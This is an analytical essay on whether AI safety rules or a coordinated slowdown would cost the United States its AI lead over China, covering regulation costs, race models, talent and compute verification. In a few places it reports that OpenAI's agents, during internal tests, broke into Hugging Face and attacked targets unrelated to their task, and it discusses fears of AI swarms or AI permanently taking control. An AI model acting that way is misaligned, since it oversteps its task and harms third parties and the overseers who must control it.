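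The studies are more relevant to a company just below a threshold, such as a startup that has spent $900 million. They also suggest the kind of rule matters a lot. The GDPR limited the use of personal data, which many apps relied on for income. Similarly, a law that made labs discard much of their training data could do far more damage than one that made them publish reports.

In studies of medical devices, liability has both discouraged and encouraged innovation. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that American companies developed fewer new medical implants after lawsuits made suppliers of the plastics used in implants fear liability. But they also found that laws limiting doctors' liability reduced patenting of medical devices, probably because doctors had less reason to buy safer equipment. Liability may therefore hold back some AI products while creating a market for methods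 that make AI safer.

### How much of the lead would rules cost?

Suppose that safety rules slowed American AI research by 5.4 percent, the French estimate for the whole economy, and didn't slow China's. The United States would lose about 20 days of progress a year, and a six-month lead would last about nine years. If the rules halved the pace of research instead, as the GDPR halved the rate at which new apps arrived, the same lead would last one year. Sacks' warning is reasonable for rules that slow research that much, but the federal bills mostly resemble the milder rules.

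How much reviews before release slow a lab also depends on what the lab does in the meantime. If it keeps using the new model internally and training the next one, a 30-day review delays every release by 30 days, but the delay doesn't grow from one model to the next. If the lab released three models a year and had to stop work during each review, it would lose three months of work a year. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could force a lab to stop work, since it can cover development and internal use, but only for a model that officials find imminently dangerous.

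The Trump administration doesn't apply the same standard to its chip policy. BusinessWorld's *Big Tech always gets its way with this White House* (2025) says China is a "useful bogeyman" until technology companies want to sell to it. If weeks of regulatory delay can endanger the US lead, selling China hundreds of thousands of H200 chips should worry the administration more.

### What China requires of its own developers

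Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a government security assessment and file their algorithms before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. By the end of 2025, more than 700 large models had completed the filing, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Companies must also label AI-generated content, and the internet regulator can fine or suspend those that break the rules.

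A 2024 technical standard shows what the assessment covers. The developer needs at least 2,000 test questions on subjects such as banned political content, discrimination and privacy. At least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5 percent of harmless ones.

Hogue-Spears argues that a published procedure helps companies plan, and notes that Baidu released its chatbot Ernie Bot to the public 16 days after the rules took effect. But Baidu had first shown Ernie Bot in March 2023, so the public waited more than five months for it, whereas OpenAI needed no regulatory permission to launch ChatGPT.

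| | China's rules | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Before public release | Security assessment and filing | Published report, no approval needed |
| Main concern | Content, labeling and personal data | Mass casualties, cyberattacks and loss of control |
| Research and internal use | Outside the 2023 rules | Incident reports and possible emergency orders |
| Typical burden | Delays public services | Adds evaluation and reporting costs |

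China does regulate AI, though it arguably does little to restrict the *development* of powerful models. Its 2023 rules exempt research and internal tools. Its Framework 2.0 names loss of control as a risk and recommends automatic cut-offs, but it is only guidance. If the FRONTIER Act became law, American labs would face stricter rules on catastrophic risk than Chinese labs, which would still face stricter rules on what their models may output.

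Beijing also restricts its AI industry in ways that Washington doesn't. Hogue-Spears reports that in April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its roughly $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI agent startup. Founders who can't sell to a rich foreign buyer have less to gain from starting a company.

### What the rules might protect

Supporters of regulation argue that it can strengthen a country's position by making AI more secure and more widely trusted. The security benefit is easier to weigh against a country's technological lead. If China stole the weights of the best American model, much of a six-month lead could disappear at once. Assuming the theft would erase the whole lead, a security rule that slowed American labs by one month would still help preserve the lead on balance if it reduced the chance of theft by more than about 17 percentage points (1 ÷ 6). A rule that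 slowed them by a week would need to reduce it by only about 4 percentage points.

Companies have reasons to guard their models, but a company whose model weights are stolen bears only part of the national loss, so it will probably spend too little on security. Competition may make this worse. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it argued that without legal disclosure requirements, labs could face growing incentives to cut back on safety to keep up with rivals. A rule that applies to every lab in a country removes some of that pressure, but it doesn't stop foreign labs from cutting back.

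The evidence that regulation increases AI use by building trust is weaker. About eight in ten Americans want more AI regulation, according to *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China*, but this doesn't show that they would use AI more if they got it. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, about two thirds of people said they used AI regularly, though fewer than half were willing to trust it, so distrust evidently doesn't stop ordinary use. Distrust may matter more in hospitals and banks, which have to answer for mistakes, but nobody has shown that frontier safety laws speed up adoption there.

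Europe's lack of leading AI companies is poor evidence for either side. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite it as a sign of the dangers of over-regulation, but they also mention Europe's shortage of venture capital. American labs were already well ahead before the EU's AI Act began to apply in 2025.

### Researchers and data centers

Limits on hiring from abroad may threaten the American lead more than safety rules do. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite the research group MacroPolo's count that more than two thirds of top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad, though MacroPolo's 2022 figures put the share at about 63 percent. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency that Chinese researchers come to the United States for higher salaries, more compute and talented colleagues. When one of them can't get a visa, the American lab loses a researcher whom a Chinese competitor may then hire.

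In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the main route for skilled workers hired from abroad. A frontier lab can easily pay that for a leading researcher, but a university or a startup often can't. The economist Britta Glennon found that when the United States restricted these visas in the 2000s, American multinationals hired more people abroad, especially in Canada, India and China. The most international companies added about nine jobs abroad for every ten visas they failed to get, so they kept much of the talent that the United States lost.

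Local opposition to data centers has so far done less to reduce the American lead. The monitoring project Data Center Watch estimated that it blocked or delayed $98 billion worth of American projects in the second quarter of 2025 alone. That is a lot even compared with the $725 billion that Graylin and Rosenwasser expect the largest cloud companies to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. But many of those projects will go ahead later or in another county. If opposition permanently reduced American compute by a tenth, the compute advantage over China would fall from 7 to 1 to about 6.3 to 1. That would shorten the American lead by about two weeks, according to the method used earlier to estimate the gap in models.

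In June 2026 New York's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium on data centers. The Heritage Foundation's *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* includes it in a "flurry of misguided regulatory ideas". The moratorium matters little on its own, because developers can build in other states. A moratorium in Virginia, the largest data center market in the world, or a national one like the one Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed, would matter much more. Residents have real grievances, including noise and higher electricity bills, and a state that made developers pay for new power lines might face fewer demands for a ban.

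### Restrictions without rules

A government that passes no AI law can still restrict its own labs. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California suspended the government's measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington left a parallel designation in force while it considered the case.

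In June the Commerce Department used export controls to shut down two of Anthropic's models. Froman argues in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that without a proper law, the government can regulate AI companies only through improvised measures like this, which the companies can't predict. Investors have to allow for that risk, and labs have no rules they could follow to reduce it. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency orders. Officials could still try other legal grounds, such as the Pentagon's procurement powers, but a lab facing an emergency order would at least get written reasons, a hearing and an expiry date.

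## Would a deliberate slowdown give up the lead?

Most of the safety rules before Congress would set American labs back by days or weeks a year. A deliberate slowdown could set them back by months or years, so the warning about losing to China is a stronger objection to a slowdown than to any other restriction. The idea used to come mainly from academics and activists, but in July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, though they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Their reason was that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face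 prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### The dispute of September 2026

In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI was speeding up the development of the next generation of AI, and in July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

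Amodei proposed three steps, with labs continuing to train models throughout. First, labs would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments because some agreements between competitors raise legal problems. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that compliance could be verified.

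His rivals agreed within hours. Altman wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*).

President Trump opposed a slowdown. He posted "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and told reporters in Ireland that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. He called the companies' fears "a hoax" in a phone call to Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference and has also dismissed AI risks as overblown. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) also quotes David Sacks, who suspected Amodei of wanting rules that would hobble newer competitors. Sacks said that a lab frightened by its own unreleased models could simply slow down, and should "stop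 pretending you need anyone else's permission".

House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said that a moratorium would lose the competitive edge to China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought that labs should answer for what they create, but that it was important to stay ahead of China.

Chinese commentators saw little difference between the two camps. Writing in the state-run Global Times, Qi (2026) pointed out in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that Amodei also wanted tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, told the newspaper that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". China's foreign ministry criticized "fear-mongering" and called for open development. The Global Times reflects the official line, so it is a poor guide to what Chinese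 researchers think. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a widely shared blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expected AI to match his own skills within a year. Liu wrote that holding back would achieve nothing because other companies would carry on, and that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

Amodei's motives are open to question. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition between labs is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public. A leading company can gain from rules that keep every company in its current position. It also has the most to lose from a slowdown that only it observes, which answers Sacks's point about permission. Amodei's motives don't determine whether the United States would lose its lead.

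### From September to December

AI topped the agenda for Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The visit led to a hotline for reporting AI incidents and an agreement to begin talks. Neither requires anyone to slow AI development, though the hotline could keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack.

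At the United Nations, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, while China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a global framework based on consensus. Other leaders called for a slower pace and more coordination. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed these calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI risks, but wanted practical solutions.

The White House later moved some way toward Amodei's first step. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence advocated measures similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. In the same November essay, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself entirely without people, and regulate the pace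 of frontier development. The law was still only an outline in early December. He still wanted to hold talks with China and keep the export controls.

### How long a lead lasts

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how long the lead would last under a slowdown. Suppose the United States is L months ahead, measured at China's present pace, and that both countries now progress equally fast. The United States then slows to a share s of that pace. If a share f of China's progress comes from following American labs, that part slows too, so China's new pace is (1 − f) + f × s. China gains on the United States by the difference between the two paces, which is (1 − f)(1 − s) months each month, so the lead lasts L ÷ ((1 − f)(1 − s)) months.

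With a lead of eight months, near the middle of most estimates, China would catch up after this many months:

| American pace | f = 0 | f = 1/3 | f = 1/2 | f = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 |
| Half speed | 16 | 24 | 32 | 48 |
| Four fifths | 40 | 60 | 80 | 120 |

A gentler slowdown makes the lead last longer but gives no more total time for safety work. At half speed with f = 0, the United States makes eight months of progress in 16 months, so it reaches each new capability up to eight months later than it would at full speed. A full stop of eight months causes the same delay. Whatever the pace, the United States can delay by at most L ÷ (1 − f) before China catches up, as shown in the table's first row.

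Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the danger, and that coordinated pacing wouldn't sacrifice the American lead. In this model, if China doesn't agree to slow down, a one-year delay uses up the whole lead when f is a third and half of it when f is two thirds. A two-year delay uses up the whole lead in both cases. His claim about the lead therefore depends on slowing China as well, through an agreement or tighter controls.

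### How much China depends on American progress

There is little evidence on f. The best available estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer than the lead because China would have less to distill and fewer American discoveries to use. In the model, this implies that f is between a third (1 − 8 ÷ 12) and two thirds (1 − 4 ÷ 12). The one-year figure is the group's judgment rather than a measurement, and its members favor a slowdown.

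The analysis described in *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* goes further and compares the United States to a speedboat pulling a water skier. That would make f equal to 1, and China could never overtake the United States, however much the United States slowed down. This is too strong, since *America First*, an essay that takes seriously the possibility of slowing China this way, notes that Chinese labs have invented several techniques that American labs now rely on. The essay describes its argument as speculation and suggests measuring how much of each foreign model derives from American ones.

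The follower effect would probably also weaken during a slowdown. Chinese labs might hardly slow down in the first months, because they could still catch up on American work they hadn't yet copied. As they drew closer, they would have less left to copy and more reason to do their own research. Both would make the real lead shorter than a constant f suggests.

*America First* also raises the possibility of American labs releasing models more slowly while continuing to improve them in private. This would deprive Chinese labs of models to distill and might even lengthen the American lead. But it would not reduce the danger that worries Amodei most, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI's own tests.

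### When progress speeds itself up

In the model, each country's pace is constant, but that assumption would fail if AI made AI research much faster. Suppose the United States goes at half speed with a lead of eight months and f = 0. After eight months the lead has shrunk to four. If China's models then become good enough to double its pace while American labs stay at half speed, China gains 1.5 months every month and catches up in under three more. The lead then lasts less than 11 months in total, compared with 16 if China's pace had stayed constant.

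The United States could lift its limit once it saw this coming, and with about seven times China's compute, it could probably accelerate more than China could. But officials would have to notice in time, and the evidence might be inside a Chinese data center.

Compounding also affects when to slow down. A month of delay is worth more once AI systems are good enough to help with safety research, so a country might do best to keep its lead now and use it to slow down later. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive slowing makes sense around the point when companies would rather lose all their human programmers than stop using AI. Its members expect this to happen between 2027 and 2030, but disagree about whether to start slowing sooner. Waiting is also risky, because AI may pass a more dangerous point before everyone agrees that it has reached this one.

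### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known formal argument that racing is dangerous. In its model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0, which makes disaster certain, and 1, which rules it out. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. If its AI causes a disaster, everyone suffers equally.

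The teams also differ in how much they mind losing. Enmity, e, is 0 if a team is just as happy for a rival to succeed safely and 1 if it thinks that would be as bad as a disaster. Suppose the teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by a margin d. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level below s − d, so its chance of success is at most s − d. If the runner-up lets the leader win, the outcome is worth s × (1 − e) to it. It has no reason to undercut the leader's safety if s × (1 − e) is at least s − d, which is true when s is no more than d ÷ e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of d ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1, and still win.

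With a margin of 0.3 and complete enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Halving the enmity or doubling the margin raises safety to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40 percent. More teams usually make the race more dangerous because the best two tend to be closer together. If skill is spread evenly over a range, the average gap between the top two is a third of that range with two teams and a sixth with five.

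Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that danger increases when teams know more about each other's skill, because a team that knows it is just behind has the most reason to take risks. This is weak evidence against letting outsiders inspect labs, since the teams in the model can't make agreements, and inspections are useful mainly for checking that everyone keeps to them.

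The model makes the strong assumptions that there is one race with one prize and that each equal increase in safety reduces speed by the same amount. But a safer product can also sell better, and Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in 2019 that customers, courts and regulators give companies reasons to be careful that would be absent from a pure race. The model also leaves out followers who copy the leader. And it assumes that every team knows how dangerous its choices are, so it underestimates the risk from a government whose president considers the danger a hoax.

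Other critics object to thinking about AI as a race at all. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of a race could encourage shortcuts and conflict. In the model, this would raise e. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly argues that Washington's winner-takes-all view of China makes war more likely, possibly over Taiwan. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but asks why anyone should expect the winner to control an AI so powerful that a small lead in it outweighs factories, energy and alliances. This is a good objection to racing for a decisive advantage, but a weaker one to wanting a modest lead, which in the model lets the leader take more precautions.

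### Spending part of the lead

The simplest option is for the United States to slow down alone while it is still ahead. The AI Futures Project suggests several ways to do this:

- Labs stop improving their frontier models for a while and use all their compute to serve customers.
- Labs use at least 70 percent of their compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves 5 percent for making models more capable.
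- Labs may use AI to help with AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Outside assessors estimate each lab's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government sets a monthly limit.

Safety research is hard to tell apart from other research, so labs would have to publish most of the results from the 25 percent of compute reserved for safety. A lab that used this compute to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. Unfortunately, China would also benefit, though auditors could let labs keep some details secret.

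A slowdown based on a fixed share of compute gains much of its time early, when models are less dangerous and less useful for safety research. The AI Futures Project therefore prefers limits on risk, but these depend on the assessors' judgment. A government could misuse them against a company it dislikes, which is a real concern after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

The main objection to a slowdown is that it would help China, as Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. It adds that slowing down while rushing to improve security might even leave the United States with a larger lead, because China could otherwise steal the best models soon after American labs finish them. That is plausible only if security improves as planned. A slowdown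 without better security would give up part of the lead and leave the models just as easy to steal.

Even supporters of a slowdown don't claim that it would make AI safe on its own. In an example with invented numbers, the AI Futures Project supposes that a full-speed race carries a 75 percent chance that AI permanently takes control from people, and that the United States could cut this to about 40 percent while staying ahead of China. Anyone who believes numbers like these would have good reason to accept losing most of the lead, but the plan is much harder to justify for someone who puts the danger at 1 percent.

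The benefit also depends on what labs do with the time. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much, whereas current models show many of the faults researchers need to study. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

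### Tightening denial first

Amodei would combine a slowdown with stricter chip controls and measures against distillation. In the arithmetic above, the controls and measures would slow China directly. If f is a third and American labs could stop all copying, China's pace would fall to two thirds of its present level. The United States could then slow to two thirds of its own present pace and keep its whole lead.

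Slowing American models slows Chinese labs only while those labs depend on them. Preventing all copying is also unrealistic, because many of the methods Chinese labs use come from published papers.

A bigger problem is that new chip controls might work too slowly. Amodei thinks AI agents could become very dangerous within a year, and new controls might take as long to have an effect as those on high-bandwidth memory, which are two years old. Better enforcement of existing controls, especially against smuggling and rented chips, could help sooner.

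Denying China technology also makes China and the United States more hostile to each other. The race model suggests that doubling the lead gains nothing if hostility doubles too. Supporters of denial can answer that Beijing already believes the United States is trying to contain it, so further controls would add little hostility. A larger lead also improves safety only if the country ahead uses the extra time for safety work, and the officials who most favor denial tend to be the least interested in slowing down.

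### Agreeing on limits with China

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could gain about a year at most by slowing down alone, while an international agreement could gain years and possibly decades. An agreement is also closer to what most campaigners want. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, even Pause AI, the most radical group the post discusses, mainly asks for an international pause under a treaty that China would also sign.

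Whether such an agreement could hold depends partly on what each country wants. Axios called the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would rather race even if it knew the other would slow down. If the governments were in the same position, an agreement would need penalties for cheating as well as inspections. But if both feared losing control of AI more than coming second, each would prefer to slow down as long as the other did, and inspections could be enough.

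The blog Continuations proposes inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which visits declared nuclear sites and can demand access to others at short notice. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight detailed proposals of this kind and divided the work into three tasks: checking that monitored data centers obey the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They think the first two are technically feasible. Inspectors can have a data center's power cut off if they aren't sure what it is doing. Governments could halt production of advanced chips if tracking failed, because so few companies can make them.

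Finding hidden chips is harder. Satellites can reliably spot data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. That many chips would need about ten months to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. If better methods keep cutting the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, then two years later about 1,100 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but the large sites it has identified hold only 15 percent of the total. Beijing would also have to declare chips that reached China illegally, and it might be unwilling to admit having them or unable to count them.

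An imperfect agreement can still be useful. A hidden site of 10,000 chips would be tiny beside the largest data centers, so cheating on that scale would matter little at first. It would matter more as training came to need less compute, or if the agreement left large numbers of idle chips in both countries. If the agreement collapsed, those chips could speed up AI progress very suddenly. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", which would keep either side from benefiting from its stockpile.

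China also has less reason to accept limits if they preserve its disadvantage. Xi has called for strong regulation of AI, but *America First* reports that Chinese leaders have also warned against "new historical injustices" in AI. Amodei wants Beijing to cooperate on safety while Washington keeps the chip controls, which amounts to asking China to stay behind. Washington might have to offer something in return, such as chips that may operate only in monitored data centers. That would weaken the controls but let inspectors monitor more of China's compute.

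Negotiating a joint slowdown with China would take time. The United States could slow down first and negotiate while still ahead, but its lead would shrink each month. If China would need a year to catch up with a United States that had stopped completely, then under the same assumptions it would need about two years to catch up with one going at half speed.
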